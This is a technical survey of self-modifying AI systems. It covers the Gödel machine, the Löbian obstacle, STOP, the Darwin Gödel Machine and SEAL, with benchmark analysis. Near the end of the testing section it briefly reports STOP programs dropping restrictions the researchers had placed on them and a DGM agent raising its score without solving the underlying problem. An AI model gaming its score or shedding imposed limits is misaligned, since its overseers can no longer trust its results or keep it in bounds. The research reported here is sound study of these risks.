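# Self-modifying AI systems in practice, from the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

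## What self-modification means, and the Gödel machine's demand for proof

A self-modifying AI system changes its own program, training data or weights. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that are set by training and determine how the network behaves. The idea of self-modification is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For decades, work on the subject was mostly theory and small experiments. Since 2023 researchers have built working systems around language models, which are neural networks that are trained on text and can write programs.

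A typical system today is an agent: a language model together with a scaffold that lets it carry out tasks by using tools. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model, made up of prompts, tools and the steps in which the program calls the model. A system like this can change several things in itself:

- The scaffold. A new prompt or tool alters what the agent does and leaves the model alone. A model whose weights do not change while the system around it does is a frozen model.
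- The search procedure, meaning the part that generates candidate changes and picks among them. A change here affects every later round of improvement.
- The training data, if the system writes or selects the examples from which its model will learn.
- The training code, which turns data into weights.
- The weights. Systems usually change these by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a small set of data. Editing them by hand is hard because of their opacity: neither people nor the model itself can read off from the weights how they produce behaviour.

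Recursive self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system better at making the next improvement. A program that rewrites its own prompts and then plays better chess has modified itself, but the process is recursive only if the new version is also better at rewriting prompts.

A self-modifying system needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. Designers usually start with a utility function, which scores how well a program or an outcome does. They then have to decide what evidence is enough to show that a change will raise the score. The strictest standard comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, who proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003) that a system should rewrite itself only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is useful.

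### How the machine works

The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. The machine runs once, for *T* time steps. At each step, its memory has a state *s*, which is a long string of bits, and the outside world has a state *Env*. The initial software consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher, which run alongside each other. The problem solver acts on the world and can be any existing method, even a poor one.

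In the standard version the utility function is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its surroundings. A designer could substitute another formal goal, such as maximizing the worst-case outcome.

The machine needs premises to prove anything about its future reward, so the designer writes a set of axioms into the initial software. Some describe the hardware, instruction by instruction. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a 64-bit instruction pointer goes up by one unless a certain bit signals a jump. Others give the resources each operation uses, the inputs that count as reward, whatever the designer knows about the environment, the exact initial contents of memory and the utility function itself. The rest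 are the ordinary axioms of arithmetic and probability. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since it can include a routine that prints the program.

A short program can generate a long proof, so the searcher tests proof techniques, which are small programs that output proofs, instead of going through proofs one at a time. These programs can extend a proof in only a few ways, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so they cannot introduce an incorrect step. A technique can also read part of the machine's memory and add the contents to the proof as a time-stamped theorem. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn what it outputs.

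Along with the proof, a technique writes a candidate program called *switchprog*, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function. Whether it ever runs depends on one bit of memory, the *switchbit*. If the bit is 1, control passes to *switchprog*; if it is 0, the old software carries on. The machine sets the bit to 1 only when the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which has this form:

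u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

The sign ⊕ means "the same state, but with this bit set to this value". The whole formula means that, at time t₁, the machine can expect more utility if it hands over to the new program than if it lets the old one continue. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the theorem and making the switch take time. If t₁ is too close, the machine does not switch.

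This inequality can be proved without calculating either side. Suppose *switchprog* would double the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher but use up a few steps of a very long lifetime. It is enough to prove that the speedup would gain more reward than those steps would lose, whatever the total reward may be.

### Why Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite optimal

Schmidhuber's inequality accounts for better rewrites that the machine would find later if it kept searching. This matters because the machine compares one candidate with the status quo and takes it if it is better, and greedy methods of this kind tend to get stuck at a solution that is merely better than its neighbours. The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of letting the old software continue, which includes letting it continue to search. If the searcher would find a far better rewrite an hour from now, the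 value of that rewrite already counts towards the value of not switching. The inequality then fails, so true axioms yield no proof of it. Whenever the machine does switch, therefore, switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would have found.

The same reasoning covers later changes. The left-hand side includes everything the new program will do, including its own rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a separate mechanism to supervise the one that makes the rewrites. This reasoning also guards against the machine replacing its utility function with one that promises huge rewards for nothing, because any change to the utility function must be provably better by the old one.

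A "globally optimal" rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms, utility function and searcher the designer started with. A much better program may exist, but if the original searcher would need a thousand years to find it, waiting has lower expected utility and the machine is right to use the program it has already found.

### What the search costs

That makes the speed of the initial searcher important. The searcher gives shorter proof techniques more time. A technique *w* of *l* bits has probability P(w) = 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves its share of the time. In each phase *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ. It runs each one for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, then undoes its effects on working memory before trying the next.

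A technique that is 40 bits long has probability 2⁻⁴⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the 512 steps it gets in phase 49 are too few, and the 1,024 it gets in phase 50 are enough. But phase 50 as a whole can use up to 2⁵⁰ steps, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, because the searcher also runs all the other short techniques. At a billion steps a second, that takes 13 days, and the earlier phases can roughly double the time. A 50-bit technique that needs the same 1,000 steps takes about 36 years.

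Forty bits is five characters of text, and few people would expect to fit a useful argument about a computer's whole future into five or six characters.

Schmidhuber proves that this search has an optimal order of complexity, meaning that it takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest technique would need by itself. However, the constant is 1/P(w), which is about a trillion in the example. Schmidhuber makes much the same complaint about earlier "optimal" methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter, whose fixed search routines are typically slowed by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Unlike those methods, the Gödel machine can in principle escape the constant by rewriting its searcher, but the original searcher still has to find the first such rewrite, and that search is subject to the original slowdown. Schmidhuber ends the paper with the practical question of which theorems a designer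 should supply at the start so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

### Changes it cannot prove, and worlds it cannot describe

Even with unlimited time, the machine would miss some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and "this rewrite is useful" can be one of them. Schmidhuber concedes that the machine ignores such a rewrite. More recently, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) showed that there can be no universal certifier, a procedure that correctly judges every proposed modification of every agent. The Gödel machine is consistent with this result because it doesn't have to judge every proposal; it makes only the rewrites it can prove useful.

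Schmidhuber replies that people are no better off, because if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness then "humans cannot do much either". This seems only half right. People can't prove the unprovable, but they often adopt unproved changes because they tried them and the results were good. Schmidhuber's own earlier work did this too. The success-story algorithm of the 1990s let a learner modify itself, measured whether reward then came in faster, and undid the modifications that had not helped. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 returns to testing, with scores on programming benchmarks in place of proof. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard between proof and simple testing. A change needs a statistical certificate of improvement, and the system limits the risk of wrong acceptances over the whole run of changes. Like the other two methods, it can't guarantee,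 as a proof would, that every accepted change is useful.

The guarantee depends on the axioms about the environment. When critics asked whether formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world, Schmidhuber replied that the axioms can include uncertainty. The designer only has to specify a set of possible probability distributions that contains the true one, and the machine then proves statements about expected reward. If the true environment lies outside that set, a valid proof can still lead to a harmful rewrite. A wider set reduces this risk but makes useful theorems harder to prove. Axioms about the hardware can also be wrong, since real chips sometimes fail, and Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic version would treat its own theorems as only probably true.

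### The Löbian obstacle

A further difficulty appears when the rewritten machine would also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through it in a simplified model. The agent in this model has a default action and departs from it only if it has a proof, in some formal theory T, that the alternative is at least as good.

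Suppose this agent considers handing over to a successor of the same design, which checks its proofs in a theory T′. A person would find the step easy to justify. The successor will depart from its default only with a proof that the departure does no harm, and what it proves is true, so it will do at least as well as its default. For the agent to reason this way, T must contain the following principle for every relevant statement φ:

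if T′ proves φ, then φ

If the successor uses the same theory, then T′ is T. When φ is the statement 0 = 1, the principle becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So a consistent T can't contain the principle, and the agent can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. If T does contain the principle, it is inconsistent and proves every statement, including that a disastrous rewrite is a good one.

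Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle is more than a quirk of formal logic, using the example of an agent whose only goal is that someone eventually press a certain button. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, its next self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed. Either way the goal is safe, so it does nothing. The next self is in the same position and reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. This "procrastination paradox" doesn't depend on a particular logic, only on an agent trusting its successors too much. On this view, the Löbian obstacle is a consequence of using a theory that avoids the paradox.

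There are partial ways around it. An agent can start with a strong theory and let each successor use a slightly weaker one, but an agent that starts seven levels above the weakest theory can justify only seven rewrites. Another construction uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which can prove the next one sound for a limited class of statements, such as "the system never does X", where anyone can check whether the system has done X by a given time. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves in environments with a suitable causal structure.

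The Gödel machine is a harder case because its default is to keep running unchanged. To prove that a switch is strictly better, it must prove that continuing would be worse. But it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that its later self might derive a contradiction, use it to "prove" anything at all, and by luck adopt the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that their proof for the easier case does not carry over. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which an outside observer may accept but the machine can't use as a premise in its own proofs.

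How much this obstacle matters depends on the rewrite. Schmidhuber describes a world in which the best policy is to press a lever forever, but the initial software is running a long set-up phase that earns no reward. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. Because the new behaviour is fixed and every delay loses reward, the proof doesn't have to show that any future reasoning is sound. The obstacle applies to the open-ended case people wanted the machine for, a long chain of versions that each judge the next.

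Some researchers think the problem comes from requiring certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch theorems under which agents that maximise expected utility have no incentive to modify themselves. One of these theorems assumes that the agent has no trouble coordinating with its own other decisions, an assumption they call unjustifiable. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic scheme, designed to avoid the obstacle, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost its original form. The problem seems smaller for probabilistic agents, but it remains unsolved.

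### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber's group tried to build the machine. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber began with *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and followed it with "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", a chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012).

Bas Steunebrink described the state of the project in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The group had a platform for running a Gödel machine, called Sleight, but had not finished the machine itself. A program running on Sleight could inspect and change its own code, its variables and its record of unfinished function calls, and could interrupt itself to do so at about 50 million points a second. Steunebrink considered self-inspection solved.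 The group still had to encode the rules by which the system runs in a program running on that same system, so that the system could prove things about them. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. It was also unclear how existing theorem provers would handle code that contained the prover and was running while the prover reasoned about it. Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" that one could program such a machine, start it and wait.

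*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a working but more modest version of the idea, a programming system that can change the rules by which it interprets programs, provided each change comes with a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. One permitted change lets a number act as a multiplication operator, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The rules for accepting changes can also be changed, subject to a further check one level up.

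Amin's proofs establish a much weaker result than a target theorem. They show that a change preserves the old behaviour, not that it improves the system. This makes them feasible, because they require no axioms about the outside world and no forecast of lifetime reward. They also need no blind search, since a person or a language model can propose both the change and its proof. Neither has to be trusted, because the checker verifies the proof.

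### A complete description of itself

Both designs work on ordinary programs whose rules someone has written down. The Gödel machine starts with a complete formal description of itself, including the initial bits in memory and the effect of each instruction. It must be able to derive consequences from that description, but it doesn't need to understand itself in any richer sense.

A trained neural network contains no such description of itself. An engineer could write an exact one, since the weights are known and the arithmetic that uses them is simple. But it would be nearly useless for this purpose, because no one knows how to prove from billions of weights how much reward the network will earn, or how much more it would earn after a change. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Schmidhuber's optimality result to a program that improves itself by introspection, but the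 construction takes its axioms and utility function from outside, as data that the program can read but not alter. For a system built on a real language model, someone would still have to write axioms strong enough to prove something useful about the weights.

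## Testing instead of proof: STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

A designer who gives up on proof can let a system try changes to itself and keep the ones that test well. This requires only a way to run each new version and a score for comparing versions. Nobody has to write axioms about the weights or inspect them.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that proving a change helps is infeasible even when the change is small. The effect of an apparently helpful addition, such as a tool that runs tests, depends on the model's training and the task, and the tool may help a programming agent in one setup but confuse it in another. Adding the tool and measuring the result is easier than proving what it will do.

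Language models also provide better candidate changes. The Gödel machine's initial searcher goes through short programs blindly, while a language model can use a description of the goal to generate an edit that a programmer might make. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) of 2023 and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of 2025 both rely on this ability to rewrite the scaffold around a frozen model.

### STOP: an improver applied to itself

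Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start from what they call an improver, a program that takes another program and a utility function and returns a better program:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

Here, s is the program to improve, u is the utility function and L is the language model, which the improver can call but not look inside. The researchers wrote the short first improver themselves. It shows the model the program and a description of the utility function, asks for several better versions of the program, scores them and returns the best.

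An improver is a program too, so an improver can work on its own code, provided there is a utility function for improvers. STOP uses the average score that an improver's results achieve on a set of tasks D, where each task consists of a utility function and a starting program:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Each round applies the current improver to itself:

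Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In the first round, the hand-written improver prompts the model for better versions of its own code, tests each version on the tasks in D and returns the one with the highest average score. In the second round, that version repeats the process on its own code. This takes a lot of computation, because scoring a single candidate means running it on every task, and each run calls the model many times.

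The formula measures how well an improver improves ordinary programs, not how well it improves improvers. Zelikman and colleagues expected the two skills to be correlated but pointed out that they might not be.

Their main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of 10 bits with a label showing whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd, but a few labels are wrong. A program has to work out the rule from the examples and predict the correct labels of new strings. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. The researchers chose this puzzle partly because solutions to better-known ones are easier to find online. They scored candidates on 20 instances of the puzzle and then tested the resulting improvers on 50 new ones.

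With GPT-4, average accuracy on the new instances rose over one to three rounds, across five runs. With GPT-3.5 it fell, even though the first improver did slightly better with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%). Only 3 of 25 GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. Accuracy also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model, but more slowly, partly because many of its edits were harmless, such as rewording a prompt.

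GPT-3.5 often generated sensible ideas but faulty code to implement them. In some runs the loop ended up with an improver that returned every program unchanged, so no later round could make progress. Testing can pick the best of several proposals, but it can't help much if nearly all are bad.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better GPT-4 improvers, after four rounds, and used it without further changes on five other tasks:

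| Task | Starting program | First improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (a programming-contest problem) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (placing facilities at locations) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (satisfying a logical formula) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

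The new improver did better on all five, although the gain on quadratic assignment was tiny. While GPT-4 was rewriting the improver, its prompts contained only placeholders in place of the parity puzzle, which makes it less surprising that the result was a general search method. Many of GPT-4's proposals were standard, such as keeping the best few versions and developing each of them, or breeding new versions from old ones. Some resembled scaffolds that researchers published only after GPT-4's training data ended.

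Zelikman and colleagues write that "this is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model stays the same. They also did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than the ones experts build by hand.

### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps a single improver, so one bad round harms all the later ones. The DGM, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, keeps an archive of all the working agents produced so far and can develop any of them further. The agent that takes the programming tests also edits its own code, so the DGM has no separate improver.

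The system is designed this way because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so an agent that scores better on programming should also be better at modifying itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents this as a fact, but Zhang and colleagues call it a key assumption.

The first agent is a simple Python program around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The researchers used two benchmarks:

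- SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from open-source Python projects, which people have checked to make sure they are solvable. The agent has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the agent can't see.
- Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages. Most of them require writing a solution in a single file. In the Polyglot runs, agents used OpenAI's o3-mini for the exercises and Claude for editing themselves.

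An iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The DGM draws one at random, with a probability proportional to this weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent has solved, and n is the number of its working children. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets about 0.047, so the DGM picks it about half as often.

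A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted fix, and the hidden tests with their results. It proposes one change that should help with programming in general and writes it up as a feature request. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, it could pass on the answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the logs and the modified code and found none.

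The parent then makes the requested change to its own code, which produces a child. The child first tries 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it tries 50 more. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents go on to another 140, for a total of 200. Testing in stages saves money, since running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350.

Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The DGM discards the rest, which were about half of all children on SWE-bench.

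### What 80 iterations produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations, creating one new agent in each. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, and on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

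Most of the changes were ordinary engineering. Later agents could view a range of lines instead of a whole file, and could replace one piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also checked whether a fix was empty or changed only test files, and started again if so. Some made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

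OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks using the same model. The DGM's 30-point gain therefore brought it to roughly the level of good human engineering, but it started from a deliberately stripped-down agent.

The researchers also ran versions of the DGM with one part removed or changed, which are known as ablations:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
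|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly matters. Without it the score barely moved on SWE-bench and did not move at all on Polyglot.

The version in which the first agent makes every edit tests whether improved agents are better at improving agents. The full DGM beat it by 11 points on SWE-bench, but this is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They report no repeats on SWE-bench, and none for the ablations on either benchmark. Even if both SWE-bench scores come from 200 tasks, the sampling error of the difference is about 5 points, not counting variation between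 runs. A more direct sign that the later agents were better editors is that 51.3% of the children in the full DGM could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit.

### How far to trust the scores

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50%. On 200 randomly chosen tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so scores from 43% to 57% would be unsurprising. On 60 tasks, the standard error is about 6.5 points. The 200 tasks actually used were not a random sample, and they came from only three projects, with about three quarters from the web framework Django.

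Selecting the top scorer adds a further bias. The DGM's best agent had the highest score among about 40 working agents on the same tasks the search used to score them, so its score likely reflects luck as well as ability. If 40 equally good agents each took a separate set of 200 tasks, the highest score would be about 8 points above that agent's true rate on average. The real bias is probably smaller, since the agents faced the same tasks and were not equally good.

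Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own prompts, kept whichever version scored best, and then checked the result on 600 fresh questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the loop's own scores overstated the gain by about 14 points with 16 selection tasks, 7 points with 64 and 2 points with 256. Hu and Tang did not study coding agents, so these figures are only a rough guide to the DGM. The figures suggest that a few points of its 30-point gain on SWE-bench could be luck, but not most of it.

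The DGM's gain on Polyglot shrank in the same way, from 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search to 16.5 points on the full benchmark, which includes those 50. If the best agent's results on the 50 tasks stayed the same, it solved about 29% of the other 175, compared with about 14% for the first agent. That gain, on tasks that played no part in the selection, is too large to be sampling error.

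Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains transfer to other models. They took the best SWE-bench agent and replaced its model without changing the scaffold. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the 200 tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. Lucky runs with the old model can't explain these gains, although the scaffold could still be better suited to these 200 tasks than to others.

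On Polyglot the gains were much smaller. The best agent raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three extra tasks out of 225 in each case. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains this small can't be distinguished from no effect. Perhaps the search mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had with the original scaffold but Claude did not.

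Transfer between programming languages worked better. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the DGM on Python tasks alone and tested its best agent on other languages. That agent did about as well on them as one developed on all the languages, and much better than the agent the DGM started with.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tested the general approach more cleanly by choosing among self-edited scaffolds on one set of tasks and scoring the winner on another, with twelve runs in each setting. Their own method, which predicts how useful an edit will be from its text, gained about 4 to 8 points. On Polyglot, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57.4% to 65.2%. These gains are real but much smaller than the DGM's. One likely reason is that their starting scaffold could already run the tests and retry once, which left less to fix.

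Good scores on new tasks don't guarantee that a system is doing what its designers wanted. STOP's programs sometimes dropped restrictions that the researchers had placed on them. Sakana AI reports that in a side experiment with the DGM, an agent raised its score without solving the underlying problem. Proof alone would not fix this, because a Gödel machine also optimizes for whatever its utility function rewards.

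### What the systems cannot change

A DGM agent can edit only its own code, not the model's weights or the rules for entering the archive and choosing parents. In the code released with *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the program that runs the outer loop is in a separate file from the agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that the step that turns logs into proposals is also fixed and hand-made. STOP allows more change in one respect, since an improver can rewrite how it generates candidates and chooses among them. But the tasks, the utility functions, the number of rounds and the model stay fixed.

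Neither system changes its model's weights, so neither requires an understanding of them. This also limits each system to what its frozen model can do. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training scripts and so update the model itself, but they left this out of their experiments because training a model takes so much computation.

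## Changing weights without reading them: SEAL

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its model frozen, but a system can also change the model itself. Ordinary training improves a model without anyone needing to know what its individual weights do. Engineers choose the text the model learns from, and a standard procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights. For each weight, it calculates whether a small increase or a small decrease would make the model better at predicting that text, and shifts the weight accordingly. A model that could write useful training text for itself could use the same procedure.

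Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT tested this idea in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) with a system called SEAL. The model writes a self-edit, which is text that specifies the data or settings for its own fine-tuning. To learn an article, it might list facts that follow from it. To prepare for a puzzle, it might choose how fast and how long to train on the puzzle's examples.

### The two loops

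The inner loop tries out a self-edit. The model, with weights θ, reads some material and writes a self-edit SE. The system then fine-tunes a copy of the model on it:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text. The copy, with its new weights θ′, takes a test τ, such as a set of questions about the article. The result determines the reward:

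reward(SE, τ, θ) = 1 if the copy does better on τ than the model did before, and 0 otherwise

The outer loop trains the model to write self-edits that earn this reward. Zweiger and colleagues first tried two common reinforcement learning algorithms, but training was unstable. They settled on a simpler method in which the model writes several self-edits for the same material, and the system tests each one and fine-tunes the model on those that helped. This makes the model more likely to write similar self-edits in future. The system discards the copies used for testing, since the aim is to train the model to write better self-edits, not to teach it the practice articles.

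The reward depends on the current weights, because one version of the model may learn something new from a self-edit while another learns nothing. Ideally, the model would take its weights into account when deciding what to write, but Zweiger and colleagues note that placing them in its context, the text it can read at one time, is infeasible. For the larger of their two models, that would mean about seven billion numbers. So the model writes without seeing its weights, and the system tests every self-edit on the current version instead of reusing old results.

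### Small added matrices

SEAL fine-tunes a new copy for every test, so it uses a cheap method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices alongside each large one. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. (In practice, a fixed factor scales the product.) BA has the same shape as W, so it can alter every entry, but only in a restricted pattern. The smaller the rank r, the tighter the restriction and the fewer numbers there are to train. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, which SEAL used for learning from single passages, B and A together have about 262,000, less than 2% as many.

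### Learning facts from a passage

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, and passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia extracts with questions. The model had to answer the questions without seeing the passage. Its self-edits were lists of implications of the passage. It practised for two rounds, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage, and the system kept only the best self-edit for each. Zweiger and colleagues then tested it on 200 new passages with 974 questions, fine-tuning either on one passage at a time or on all 200 together:

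| Fine-tuning data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications, without practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL: passage and the model's own implications, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned almost nothing from the passage alone, so the form of the training text matters a great deal. With single passages, practice added 7.3 points. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's data was only 0.7 points, or about seven questions, too small to show that its data was better. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write training data about as useful as a much stronger model's. With 200 passages, practice added only 2.8 points, and this gain is less certain because each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

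The wording of the prompt mattered as much as practice. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, it reached 49.4% without practice, more than the 47.0% in the table. Asking for a "long list" of implications gave 49.3%. Part of what SEAL learned from practice may have been to write more. That can't be the whole explanation, because practice also raised the score with the rewriting prompt, to 55.6%. Two rounds of practice added 6 to 11 points with four of the five prompts and 2.5 points with the long-list prompt. Further rounds with the original prompt brought diminishing returns.

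### Choosing settings for puzzles

The other experiment used a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here the self-edit filled in a fixed set of options. The model chose which of four kinds of extra examples to generate, such as resized grids, and whether to train on all the text or only on the answers. It also set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

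The model trained on 11 puzzles, writing 15 self-edits for each, and then wrote five for each of eight new puzzles. Its success rate was 0% when it was given the examples but not fine-tuned, 20% with self-edits written before training, and 72.5% with self-edits written after it. With a setting designed by human researchers, the success rate was 100%.

These percentages are shares of 40 attempts, five self-edits for each of eight puzzles, so SEAL's 72.5% is 29 successes, compared with 8 before practice. That difference is too large to be luck, but it is weak evidence about ARC as a whole, because the researchers had picked puzzles that this model could solve with the right settings. That is also why the human-made setting scored 100%. Because that one setting worked for every puzzle, SEAL may have learned a good default rather than how to fit the settings to each puzzle.

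### Forgetting, cost and the need for answers

To see whether self-edits can accumulate, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, although it did not collapse. Gradient descent changes whichever weights help with the new text, and nothing in SEAL protects the weights that older knowledge depends on. Because the weights are hard to interpret, it is also hard to predict what an update will damage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising lost knowledge in the reward or restricting which changes an update can make, but they tried neither.

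Practice is also slow, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. The system has to fine-tune a whole model and then question it, while many other kinds of reinforcement learning only compare an answer with a key. One round of the knowledge experiment needed 750 tests and took about six hours on two high-end processors.

The tests need questions with known answers, which people had to supply for every practice passage. After practising, the model can write self-edits for new text without such questions, but it can't keep practising on text that lacks them. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

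### Editing weights that someone partly understands

A more direct approach is to find out what certain weights do and then change them. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact stored in a language model. According to the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), they intervened on the model's internal activity to find which parts it relied on to recall the fact, and the evidence pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network. ROME then makes a small change to a weight matrix there so that the model gives a different answer. Edited models can still produce plausible but unsupported claims, according to the survey.

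With ROME, people worked out which weights to change. In November 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a language model could do some of that work. In their approach, weight-space programming, a language model reads and writes a network's weights directly, without gradient descent. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the MIT group's main result, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra traced the mathematical failures of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to a single direction in two of its layers. Removing that direction changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

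That experiment used a strong model to edit a weak one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B edit a copy of itself. The model received its graded answers to practice problems and could use Python to inspect and replace the copy's weights. It could also run the copy up to 20 times and look at its hidden states, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The system blocked any form of training.

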